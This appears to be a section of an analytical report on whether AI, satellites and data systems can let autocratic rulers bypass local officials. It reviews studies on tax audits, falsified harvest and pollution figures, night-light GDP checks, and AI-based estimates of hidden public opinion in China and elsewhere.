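Tax inspectors face a similar choice when they decide which firms to audit, and in Senegal an algorithm chose badly. Inspectors picked half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring formula picked the other half. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula's choices detected 47% less evasion, and that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry those audits out. The size of the gap in detected evasion is uncertain, since an earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues) put it at 89%.

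The same tax administration thus did better with an algorithm for houses and worse with one for firms. Knebelmann and colleagues point to two differences. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, and nobody could observe true evasion in advance, so the designers based their formula on international practice rather than known answers. An algorithm for houses can learn from thousands of valuations by certified assessors, but no comparable data exist for firms because the income they hide is by definition unrecorded.

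More sophisticated methods may narrow the gap. Brockmeyer and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The gain may be larger in Pakistan, where a research summary by the EU Tax Observatory puts the net revenue from audits targeted by machine learning at 285,000 rupees each, compared with a loss of 173,000 rupees per audit in the country's actual programme. The 285,000 figure seems to be a calculation of what better targeting would earn, so it deserves less weight than a trial in which real inspectors carried out the audits.

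### Getting the money and punishing refusal

Property owners often don't pay even when they receive a correct tax bill. In a few of Kananga's neighbourhoods, collectors registered properties and delivered tax letters but left owners to pay at the ministry, and only 0.1% did. Letters that warned of fines and a summons raised compliance by about a fifth as much as using chiefs did. The fines were one and a half times the tax owed, but the authorities rarely imposed them on homeowners. In Ghana, only 22% of local governments took defaulters to court. Software can list defaulters in seconds, but somebody still has to seize their goods, and officials willing to do that are part of the ruler's coercive force.

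Technology can also remove the meeting between official and taxpayer, where a lot of bribery happens. Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, tested this with 1,498 small and medium-sized firms in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, where firms normally queued at the tax office to hand in their declarations. In late 2014 the researchers trained a randomly chosen group to file online and completed the registration for them. In that group 93% of firms adopted online filing, compared with 60% of the others, and the researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of filing online.

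Firms that switched saved almost five hours a month but did not pay significantly more tax on average. Payments doubled among firms that the tax authority's risk score marked as more likely to evade, but seem to have fallen among the rest. Okunogbe and Pouliquen interpret this to mean that officials had been helping the evaders reduce their bills. They think officials had either used what they knew about the other firms to make them pay in full or, to meet revenue targets, made them pay more than they owed.

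So the same official may cheat the ruler over one firm and raise extra money for him from another, and the software stopped both. The gain from evaders also faded, because they could go back to paper. Within six months, 22% of the riskier firms in the trained group had stopped filing online, compared with 9% of the others. A ruler could make online filing compulsory, but he would still need a second source to check whether declarations were true.

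### Matching invoices in Russia and China

Richer autocracies can check a firm's tax reports against the records of its suppliers and customers. Value added tax (VAT) is well suited to this. Suppose a furniture maker buys timber for 1,000 roubles plus 200 in VAT. The sawmill owes the 200 to the state, and the furniture maker subtracts the same 200 from its own tax bill. If the furniture maker claims the deduction but the sawmill never reported the sale, a computer can flag the mismatch without an inspector visiting either firm.

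Russia's Federal Tax Service has matched invoices this way since 2015. From 2017 it also phased in cash registers that send it a record of each sale. China started its Golden Tax project in 1994, largely to stop firms claiming deductions with forged invoices. In December 2024 China extended fully digital invoices, which firms issue through the tax authority's own platform, to the whole country.

These systems do reduce what a ruler needs from local people. When a firm's customers report its sales to the capital, a local inspector who knows the real figures is less useful to the ruler and less able to take bribes to hide them. The people who run the systems become more important. Mikhail Mishustin, who headed the Russian tax service while it introduced both measures, became prime minister in 2020. But he owed the job to Vladimir Putin, and unlike a provincial boss he had no territory or following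 of his own to bargain with.

The technology's effect on revenue is harder to measure than the effects in the experiments. Russia raised its main VAT rate from 18% to 20% in 2019, in the middle of the rollout, so higher receipts can't be attributed to the technology alone. Most of the work is also ordinary database matching. AI could plausibly add more where matching fails, such as with chains of shell companies whose invoices agree with each other but describe goods that never existed.

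### Cash, hidden owners and protected firms

Invoice matching doesn't work for the final sale to a consumer, who has no deduction to claim and no reason to care whether the shopkeeper records the sale. Some Chinese cities have turned receipts into lottery tickets to encourage customers to ask for them. Where most trade is in cash between people who keep no books, there may be no records for an AI system to read. During the Dakar census, officials found that 41% of properties were at least partly rented out, but only 2.6% of the rentals had a written contract.

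Owners are harder to identify than buildings. Knebelmann (2024) reports that field agents in Dakar could collect the owner's identification details for only about 20% of plots. Families often pass houses down without telling the authorities. A state can tax a plot without knowing who owns it by seizing the plot if nobody pays, though this requires force. It can't do the same with a bank balance or shares that a rich man keeps in his driver's name. Software that compares registers might expose some of these arrangements if one of the registers contains evidence of the true owner.

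Politically protected firms are a different problem, because the ruler may already know what they owe. Not collecting an ally's taxes is a way of giving him rents. A better algorithm would estimate the unpaid tax more accurately, but the ruler would still have to decide whether he could risk collecting it.

A ruler might gain something from knowing what his allies owe in tax, even if he collects nothing, because he can use a record of unpaid taxes to threaten an ally who becomes troublesome. In Russia, the authorities presented the oil company Yukos with tax claims worth billions of dollars after its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had fallen out with Putin. They did this without AI, more than a decade before the tax service began matching invoices nationwide, but they needed prosecutors, judges and bailiffs who were willing to act. If AI made the information easier to gather, a ruler could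 keep such a record on every rich family in the country, which might make the families more careful, or more inclined to act against him together.

### Oil revenue

A ruler with enough oil can avoid most of this. Oil comes from a limited number of fields and leaves through a few pipelines and ports, often run by a single state company. The treasury doesn't need to know who lives where, so it needs few tax collectors and no chiefs to advise them. An algorithm like the one in Dakar would save such a ruler very little.

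A ruler funded by oil still needs people who can keep the wells producing. These geologists, engineers and managers are far fewer than the tax collectors of an agricultural country, but each is harder to replace. If they stop work together, they can cut off the state's main income. Staff of Venezuela's state oil company did this in the strike of 2002–03, after which Hugo Chávez dismissed thousands of them. Some rulers reduce the risk by bringing in foreign companies, whose engineers have no tribe or party in the country. The companies take a share of the revenue, much as tax farmers did.

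## Can satellites, sensors and data replace officials' reports?

A ruler learns about harvests, factory output, construction and pollution mostly from figures that local officials compile, and he promotes or dismisses those officials based on the same figures. An official who reports a poor harvest risks his career, so he has a reason to claim a good one if the capital can't check. Satellites and automatic sensors can give the capital a way to check. Researchers have studied this for economic growth, air pollution and land use, mostly with ordinary measurement and statistics rather than AI.

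### Why officials falsify their figures

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China very quickly. He had already shown that he would punish doubters. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had to confess to being too cautious. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, rose to the Politburo.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials responded. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places soon claimed more, and by September Guangdong was claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. Chinese rice farmers today average about seven. Each of 22 provinces exaggerated its grain output for the year. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4%, while Sichuan overstated its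 output by 100% and Shandong by 308%.

China's leaders began to worry about what to do with the surplus. At Mao's suggestion, farmers cut the area sown with grain from 128 to 116 million hectares in 1959. The state took 10% more grain from the countryside and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. The famine of 1959–61 killed at least 16 million people.

Beijing had also closed off the sources that might have corrected the reports. It had banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The press reported miracle harvests, and local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside.

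In a preliminary draft paper, Fan and colleagues use decisions about grain to infer what each level of China's government knew about the famine under Mao. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to villages. By 1959 the provinces with the worst famine were already selling more back, but Beijing did not start to favour those provinces until 1961. The researchers conclude that the provinces knew about the famine and Beijing largely didn't. That follows only if Beijing would have sent relief once it knew, but Mao's government may have put exports and city rations first.

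In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015), Meng, Qian and Yared put more weight on how the state collected grain. Beijing set each region's quota in advance, based on past production, and could not easily lower it after a bad harvest. They calculate that this inflexibility accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. A satellite estimate of the 1959 harvest would have helped these victims only if the government could have changed the quotas in time.

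The central government's own demands also prompted some of the lying. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) reports that from 1958 the central government gave most counties grain-yield targets that seemed unrealistically high. In theory, a ruler who knows that his subordinates flatter him can discount what they tell him. Mao apparently didn't discount the figures enough because he wanted them to be true. Better instruments don't stop a ruler from believing what he wants, although he can't dismiss their data as disloyalty the way he can an official's bad news.

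### Checking economic growth from space

Places usually get brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites can measure this light without relying on the government. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) used it to check the growth figures of autocracies. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the study compared light with reported GDP (the value of everything a country produces) in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

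Suppose that when light increases by 10%, reported GDP typically rises by 3% in democracies and 4% in autocracies (the numbers are invented). Then either autocracies grow in ways that produce less light, or they inflate their growth figures by about a third. Martinez found a gap of roughly this size, and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

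Martinez looked at when the gap appears, and in which figures, to show that lying is the likelier explanation. In his 2018 draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, the gap is larger before elections and in years of low growth. Among poor countries, it appears only after they become too rich for a World Bank programme of grants and cheap loans, when they no longer gain from looking poor. It appears in government spending and investment, which the government reports itself, but not in exports or imports, which trading partners also record. Differences in street lighting would not produce this pattern. The size of the overstatement is less certain. The draft, which used fewer countries and years, put it at 15–30% for the most authoritarian governments.

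These are mostly lies that a government tells its public and its lenders. Martinez's results do not show that rulers are deceived, and his draft treats China, where provincial officials exaggerate growth to the national government, as an exception. But the method works just as well on a governor's figures as on a president's. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, checked growth in a similar way without satellites when he ran Liaoning province. According to a leaked American cable from 2007, he told the ambassador that he relied on electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead of the official GDP figures.

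Night lights have serious weaknesses as a measure. Martinez's data came from the American Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose satellites the Air Force designed to observe clouds. In the World Bank's *Shedding light on night lights data*, the economist John Gibson shows that their sensors assigned the maximum brightness value to 82% of Jakarta, so one of the world's busiest container ports looked no different from the streets around it. In one study of Africa, they recorded no light at all in about half of the grid squares. Researchers who tested the sensors in the American wilderness needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps with reflectors, and the satellites still detected the light on only half the nights. The sensors' sensitivity also changed from year to year, and nobody recorded by how much.

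Most of these problems matter less for Martinez than for a ruler. National totals smooth out the blurring, and his method accounts for sensor changes, which affect all countries in the same year. But a ruler who suspects one governor needs an accurate figure for one province in one year, and that province may be mostly farmland. Even with newer and far more sensitive satellites, Gibson reports only a weak link between light and rural economic activity. Farming needs little light at night, so night lights would not have helped a ruler check the grain reports of 1958.

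Work from 2025 improves the data but doesn't remove the problem. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) corrected the world's night-light record from 1992 to 2023 for blurring, capped brightness and changes of satellite. In several low-income settings, the corrected series predicted local development better than the original, especially for small areas and for changes over time. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three generations of sensors in rural China, the newest on Chinese satellites that pass over in the evening, when households have their lights on. They still call the usefulness of night lights in thinly populated areas uncertain. The choice of sensor can also change a finding. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025) re-estimated the relationship between night lights and children's weight in *Lost in Translation?* and found it was about 1.5 times as strong with the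 old DMSP data as with newer data.

Governors could also manipulate night lights if a ruler used them to decide promotions. Street lamps are cheap, and installing them could brighten a province without making anyone richer.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Sensors on the ground can measure a single thing, such as air pollution, far more precisely. During its "war on pollution", China's government connected air-quality stations to an automatic system because it suspected local officials of tampering with the readings. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied how this affected the reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across.

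The researchers used regression discontinuity design, which compares what happens just before and just after a sharp cut-off. The cut-off here was the day a city's monitoring became automatic, which they found from news reports. For each of 654 stations in 123 cities, they estimated the level of reported pollution up to that day and from that day on, allowing for the weather, and measured the jump between the two. Traffic, factory output and wind all affect the air, but there is no reason for them to change suddenly on the day someone switches on a monitor. If the reported figure jumps anyway, the earlier reports were probably too low.

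Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the increase as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average level after automation. Reported pollution rose by estimate in more than 70% of the cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33, so under-reporting was widespread. In the 2020 working paper by Greenstone, He and colleagues, under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air.

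The public had also been misled. After automation, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 28%, which suggests people had been protecting themselves too little.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced these results and found that they held up under different ways of accounting for the weather. They also used a satellite measure of haze to check whether the air itself got dirtier on the day of the switch. Haze did not change in the full sample. In one sub-sample, they found a jump with alternative weather data, but it was too small to matter. Reported pollution rose sharply while the air stayed about the same, which is strong evidence that the old figures were wrong.

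This is weaker evidence about why the earlier figures were wrong. Poor cities may have had old or badly maintained equipment as well as dishonest officials, and either would make the figures jump when a new instrument arrived. The central government gets much the same benefit in both cases. By the tests from the start of this report, the monitor does the task without relying on local officials to write down the number, although it is still located in their city.

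### How the cheating moved

In early 2016 a national air-monitoring station in Xi'an moved to a university campus. The head of the district's monitoring service secretly kept a key and remembered the computer password. He and his colleagues stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling equipment, which filtered the air before it was measured. The national monitoring centre noticed that the readings were unusually low, and in 2017 a court sent seven people to prison. In Linfen, another polluted northern city, officials and their helpers interfered with six stations about a hundred times between April 2017 and March 2018. The former head of the city's environmental bureau was sentenced to two years in prison.

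These officials had to break into a building to falsify data, which their predecessors had done by writing down false numbers. They needed accomplices, they left evidence, and their readings no longer matched those of nearby stations. Cheating was still possible, but automation had made it riskier and easier to prove.

Officials can also clean the air around the monitor, which is harder to punish. Chinese cities have sent water-spraying trucks back and forth past their monitoring stations. In January 2018, a water cannon in the northern city of Shizuishan sprayed the environmental bureau's building, which had a monitor, until ice covered the front. The readings are then accurate for the air at the monitor but not for the rest of the city.

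A water-quality station detects only pollution from upstream, so officials who want good readings have little reason to bother factories just below it. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang found in a 2020 paper that factories immediately upstream of Chinese stations released at least 57% less of the study's main pollutant than factories immediately downstream. The upstream factories were also at least 24% less productive, so the stricter enforcement had an economic cost. Accurate readings therefore gave the central government a misleading picture of pollution along the river.

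One remedy for officials cleaning up only around pollution monitors is to measure the areas between them by satellite. In 2017 China's environment ministry divided 28 northern cities into squares three kilometres wide, used satellite data to estimate the pollution in each, and sent inspectors to the worst. A satellite estimate is less precise than a monitor reading, but a mayor can't distort it by washing one street. The two work better together, because monitor readings reveal the errors in satellite estimates, and satellites cover the areas that nobody is cleaning up for show.

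### What a camera can't see

A ruler can check crops, buildings, smoke and light from outside because they leave physical traces over a wide area, but those traces often show only part of what the ruler wants to know. A satellite can show that farmers sowed a field and that the crop grew well, but not how much grain is in the barn or who took it there. It can count new schools, but not the teachers who turn up to work. A new road looks much the same from above even if the contractor used poor asphalt or sold half of it.

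Satellites and sensors usually can't show who owns a property or what people intend. The Dakar property census, for example, mapped buildings whose owners couldn't be identified. A bare field might belong to a farmer who is resting the soil, one who has fled, or one who is refusing to plant for the state. A ruler who misjudges the reason may send police to a farmer who needs seed. People's opinions and hidden loyalties are even harder to observe.

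Other records can fill some of these gaps. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022), Martinez suggests mobile phone data as another source on economic activity, and says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can verify. Electricity meters, freight records and prices can serve the same purpose if the official under suspicion doesn't control them. Mao could have learned more from a market price for grain than from most satellites. But open markets and a free press also inform everyone else, which autocrats tend to dislike. Sensors appeal to them partly because they can keep the results to themselves.

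Machine learning makes raw images usable on a large scale. People can't inspect every field in a large country each month, but a trained model can mark where a building has appeared, classify crops or estimate a harvest from how green the fields were during the season. The model normally learns from examples checked on the ground, which are expensive to collect. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, released in 2025, combines images from several kinds of satellite into a short numerical description of each ten-metre square of land. Analysts can then train a simple model on these descriptions with relatively few checked examples, which reduces the cost. In the developers' own tests, its errors were about 24% lower on average than those of the alternatives.

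But someone still has to supply the examples a model learns from, which gives local officials another chance to distort the results. A yield model trained on the official grain reports of 1958 would have treated 450 tonnes a hectare as a possible harvest. In Dakar, the government avoided this problem by paying certified assessors to value a sample of properties. A ruler would still need some honest people, but he could similarly manage with far fewer by sending inspectors from outside the province to measure a few hundred fields and keeping the choice of fields secret until they arrive.

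Prediction models also tend to give unusual places estimates that are too close to the average, because this keeps the typical error small. The estimates can therefore be accurate across a country as a whole and still miss the one district where the crop has failed, the one a ruler most needs to hear about.

Unlike an image model, an AI agent could read a governor's report, compare it with satellite estimates, building permits and power bills, and list the claims that don't fit. This is well within the kind of work that agents did in 2026, but a government would need records that the governor hasn't already edited. The agent would also raise many false alarms, since honest reports contain mistakes too, and someone would have to go and check them.

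### Acting on what the satellite shows

China's land ministry can find new construction without local officials' reports, but it still relies on those officials to determine whether the building is legal. Since 2010 it has compared satellite images of the whole country from one year to the next and marked plots where construction seems to have started. Local officials then visit each plot and report what they find. They have a strong reason to report that the building was legal, because under a 2008 rule local leaders can face punishment if illegal building accounts for 15% or more of the farmland newly built on in a year.

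Detection can achieve little on its own, as a scandal outside Xi'an shows. Developers had illegally built more than a thousand villas at the foot of the Qinling mountains. In 2014 Xi Jinping, China's most powerful leader in decades, ordered the local authorities to deal with the problem, and they reported 202 villas. They dealt with the full number, which they then put at 1,194, only after Xi had issued five more written orders and a team had arrived from Beijing in 2018. Any good satellite image would have shown the villas, so Xi could have had an accurate count much sooner, but he would still have needed people willing to confront the local party and its friends and to demolish the villas.

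Brazil has used satellites in a similar way against illegal clearing in the Amazon. A government system called DETER began sending alerts to environmental inspectors in 2004. Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha used clouds, which block the satellite's view, to test whether the system made a difference. Where clouds hid more of the forest, inspectors issued fewer fines, and more forest disappeared the following year. Clouds otherwise have little to do with law enforcement, so this is good evidence that the alerts and fines together reduced clearing.

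Yearly clearing fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, although other policies and lower crop prices probably helped too. It rose again to 13,000 in 2021, even though the satellites were still providing accurate information. President Jair Bolsonaro had this information but didn't want to use it. In 2019 he called the figures false and dismissed the head of the agency that published them, and enforcement weakened under his government.

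A ruler who wants to punish false reporting may find that too many officials are guilty. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data inflated their harvests, and most of the Chinese cities with new air monitors seem to have been under-reporting pollution. He can't dismiss every governor and mayor at once, because he has nobody to replace them with. He could punish a few as an example, but if he picks his enemies, the others will learn that loyalty protects them better than accurate figures do. He might do better to forgive old lies and punish only new ones, because an official who expects to lose his job when the true number comes out has a strong reason to delay the sensor or block it with cotton.

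## Can AI tell a ruler what people really think?

Four months after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The economist Timur Kuran, who cited the poll in a 1991 article, thought East Germans had misjudged one another because so many of them hid their discontent. He called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting your views in public because you fear the consequences of honesty. *Reputational Self-Censorship* treats self-censorship as a weak form of it, since critics who stay silent hide their views without claiming to hold different ones.

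When a ruler punishes critics, people hide their opinions or lie about them. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. Repression discourages people from opposing the ruler, but it also stops him from finding out how many want to. Rulers can check a harvest by satellite, but to judge people's loyalty they have relied on party secretaries, priests and headmen who hear what people say at home. AI would make these intermediaries less valuable if it could infer people's hidden opinions from what they write, do and complain about.

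*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts Wintrobe's idea into a formal model and finds that the dilemma also depends on what the opposition knows. Under heavy repression, neither side can tell how popular the ruler is, so he must either mobilise his forces against a threat that may not exist or hold back and risk a real one. Under mild repression, visible support is probably genuine, so opponents who see it don't challenge him. An AI system that privately told a repressive ruler he was popular would solve only part of his problem, because his opponents wouldn't know it and might still rise against him.

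### What public speech leaves out

If 30% of a country's people are hostile to the ruler and two-thirds of those pose as supporters, a system that reads everything people say in public, and understands all of it correctly, will count only 10% as hostile.

More data won't fix this and would only make the ruler more certain of the wrong number. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the estimate would usually fall within about two percentage points of 10%. With ten million people, it would usually fall within about 0.02 points.

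The ruler could correct the 10% figure by dividing it by the share of hostile people who speak openly, which is one-third. But he can't learn that share from public speech. He would see 10% hostility if 10% of people were hostile and none of them hid it, or if half were hostile and four-fifths of them hid it. If the hidden critics stay silent instead of posing as supporters, the system's estimate improves slightly to 12.5%, because it finds 10 hostile people among every 80 who speak.

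Trends can also mislead the ruler. Suppose hostility rises from 30% to 40%, while a wave of arrests raises the share of hostile people who hide their views from two-thirds to four-fifths. Visible hostility falls from 10% to 8%, and the ruler may conclude that the arrests have won people over. If fear instead fades during a crisis, and only a third of the original 30% still hide their views, visible hostility doubles from 10% to 20% even though nobody has changed their mind.

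### Predicting protests from social media

The optimistic view is that a ruler doesn't need people to be candid, because they reveal what they think in many other ways. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could turn autocracies' urge to concentrate information from a handicap into an advantage. As *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) summarises the argument, governments would collect vast amounts of data on what their subjects say and do, and use it to work out what people want and to manipulate them.

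The economists Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu give some of the best evidence for this view in a column for ProMarket. They analysed 13.2 billion posts from 2009–13 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and used simple keyword counts to predict large protests and strikes one day ahead. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.87 for strikes and 0.96 for anti-Japanese protests. Many of the useful posts came from bystanders and didn't mention the coming protest directly, so protesters could not have hidden it completely by keeping quiet.

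Qin and her co-authors conclude that leaders in Beijing are not at risk of being caught off guard, which seems too strong. Strikes are rare in any one city, so even an accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. If a city has a strike on one day in a thousand, a system that catches 80% of strikes and wrongly flags 10% of quiet days will produce about a hundred false alarms for each strike. Beijing also tolerated much of the anti-Japanese anger, so people had little reason to hide it.

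The posts also date from an unusually open period. In September 2013 China's highest court ruled that a defamatory post could lead to prison if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 shared it. Even in the open years, posts predicted less when the subject was more dangerous. In a comparison of 200 senior officials charged with corruption and 480 similar officials who weren't, posts from a year earlier scored below 0.6. Only a third of the charged officials had appeared in any post about corruption.

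Open discussion can also help the people a ruler is worried about. In March 2014 hundreds of residents of Maoming, in southern China, gathered to oppose a planned chemical plant. Someone posted pictures on Weibo at 8:38 in the morning. The post could have alerted Beijing within minutes, but it reached other people in Maoming just as fast, and tens of thousands joined the protest.

### Models trained on fearful speech

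The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace answered Harari directly in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They argued that data in an autocracy is worst where it matters most politically, because officials manipulate figures that affect their careers and citizens avoid saying anything risky. Machine learning reproduces these distortions and can make them worse. If a model wrongly rates a province as content, the ruler may stop looking for trouble there, and the lack of reported trouble then seems to confirm the rating. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists, courts and opposition parties have more freedom to point out mistakes.

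Farrell later described these as plausibility claims rather than findings. The political scientist Eddie Yang had independently developed a closely related idea, which he tested using ten million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, the posts came from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor them, so Yang could treat them as roughly what people wanted to say. He then simulated different levels of self-censorship and preference falsification, and measured how well AI trained on the resulting posts could identify posts a censor would want to remove.

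Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI models became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. A model trained on cautious posts has seen few examples of what angry people write once they stop being careful. Adding more self-censored posts to the training data made almost no difference. Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Beijing doesn't censor, improved accuracy significantly, but the model still did much worse than one trained on uncensored speech.

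The early pandemic posts were not entirely free either. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the virus in a private chat. If people were already too afraid to post some views, Yang's experiment may understate the damage.

The experiment measures how well AI censors, not how well it estimates public opinion, which is probably harder. A censor only has to recognise the hostile sentences people write, while a ruler who wants to know what people think also has to account for those who never write any.

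*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that censored text and propaganda from autocracies affect AI built in democracies, and that data from free speech in democracies helps autocracies train AI for repression. Two years earlier, Yang and Roberts had shown how censorship can change the word associations a language model learns. They trained one model on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two models associated words such as "democracy" with different adjectives. A tool built on the censored encyclopedia could therefore misjudge a citizen's tone even when the citizen wrote honestly.

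### Data that could correct the estimate

A ruler can learn more by letting people answer without revealing their own view. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same four plus "I support the leader". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70% support him.

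Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015. They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a far bigger gap. More than 90% of respondents approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments. A ruler therefore can't use how often people hide their views in one country to correct polls in another. Even within one country, an estimate made before a wave of arrests may be wrong afterward.

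Some evidence suggests that people hide their views less than Kuran's theory implies. In most autocracies, people asked to assess the regime don't answer "don't know" unusually often, as they might if the question frightened them. But this test only detects people who avoid answering, and someone frightened enough to lie will give a favourable answer instead.

An AI system could learn how public statements relate to private views from a survey of a few thousand people who answer honestly, then use this to estimate the private views of millions of others. Most of the information about private views would come from the survey, which needs respondents who trust the promise of anonymity. Autocrats tend to undermine that trust. In 2016 Russia's government labelled the Levada Center, the country's best-known independent pollster, a "foreign agent".

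Actions that involve sacrifice provide another check. People who move savings into foreign currency, leave the country or dodge conscription may have lost faith in the government, whatever they post online. Their motives are still unclear, since someone who leaves may have found a better job. Behaviour that the state rewards is not useful evidence of support. A count of the crowd at Ceaușescu's last rally would have wrongly suggested that about 100,000 people there supported him.

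A ruler could learn more from private messages if people believed they were private. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about Xi's reference to immortality. The joke disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. Anyone who notices such censorship will become as careful in a chat as in public, and the ruler will lose a source of honest opinion.

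### Complaints that local officials leave out

People often tell the government what is wrong, but officials keep the message from going further. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen showed this in a 2018 study of internal communications between a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints and the senior officials it reported to. Citizens had publicly posted accusations of corruption, but the agency systematically left these out of its reports when they implicated lower-level officials or people connected to those officials through patronage. It mostly omitted the wrongdoing rather than deleting the posts or inventing facts.

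AI could help a lot here. The missing information was already public, but no senior official has time to read every complaint from a city. A language model can read them all, group them by the official they accuse and send the original posts to the capital. Because the local agency doesn't write the summary, it can't leave anything out. Unlike estimating hidden hostility, this doesn't require guessing what people are afraid to say.

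The ruler would still need to collect complaints on a system that local officials don't control, and those officials could pressure the people who complain. China has already had this problem with petitioners who travel to Beijing to complain in person. The central government used to rank provinces by how many petitioners came from each, so local authorities sent men to intercept them and sometimes held them in unofficial "black jails". Officials might also use AI to write thousands of false complaints about a rival, and the ruler would then need someone honest to investigate.

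Complaints also come mainly from people who think the government might help. A woman who reports a corrupt mayor may still trust the ruler, and if she lost that trust too, she might never write. If complaints in a province suddenly fall, its government may have improved, or its people may have lost hope of getting help.

### Language models as readers and as imaginary citizens

Language models have become much better at following jokes, hints and sarcasm since Yang's study appeared in 2023, which should help a ruler read the evidence he has. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, uses procurement documents, job advertisements and tests of models to show that China's Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship and enhance surveillance. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says that human censors still make the final decision on ambiguous posts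 because citizens keep inventing new puns and code words, though as an activist he has reason to hope that this will continue. A good model can often guess the meaning of an unfamiliar pun from its context, but some protests contain no words to interpret, such as the blank sheets of paper that people held up against China's Covid restrictions in 2022.

Any system that flags hostile speech also needs a threshold for how suspicious a message must be. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that no threshold is safe. If it is low, the ruler treats harmless people as enemies and angers them, but if it is high, the ruler misses real threats. Rulers therefore tend to swing between tightening and abruptly loosening control, as China has done. Each swing changes how openly people speak, which makes older data a poorer guide to current opinions.

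A newer problem is that propaganda can affect the model a ruler uses to read public opinion. Waight and Yang (2026) found that state control of the media influences language models through their training data. Fortune (2026) reports that in one of their experiments, Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time after being trained on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. If a ruler asks such a model what the public thinks, its answer may partly repeat his own propaganda.

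Instead of reading people's posts, some researchers ask a model to answer survey questions as if it were, say, a 50-year-old factory worker. In 2024, Weihong Qi, Hanjia Lyu and Jiebo Luo compared GPT-3.5's simulated answers with real surveys from the United States, Germany and China. The answers were more accurate for democracies than for authoritarian settings. A 2026 model might match the Chinese surveys better, but if the original respondents were hiding their views, a closer match would only reproduce the answers they felt safe giving. Testing whether the simulation reflects what factory workers really think would still require honest answers from factory workers, which it was meant to replace.

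### Why knowing opinions may not be enough

Kuran also explained why a ruler could know almost everyone's private views and still not see a revolt coming. In a small version of his argument, ten people dislike the ruler, and one of them will protest alone. Two will join once two others are protesting, a fourth once three are, a fifth once four are, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person goes out and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She joins the first protester, which brings out the third, then the fourth, and soon all ten are in the street. Surveys taken before and after she changed would look almost the same, because the other nine people did not change.

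The opinions that matter most to a ruler may also be the hardest for AI to estimate. Farrell points out that a ruler's domestic enemies are often frustrated minorities within the ruling class. A defence minister has far more to lose from an honest remark than a factory worker does, and he probably knows which of his calls the state records. A model can learn from millions of factory workers but very few defence ministers, and those who planned coups mostly avoided writing about their plans.

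## Can AI do the work of officials and managers?

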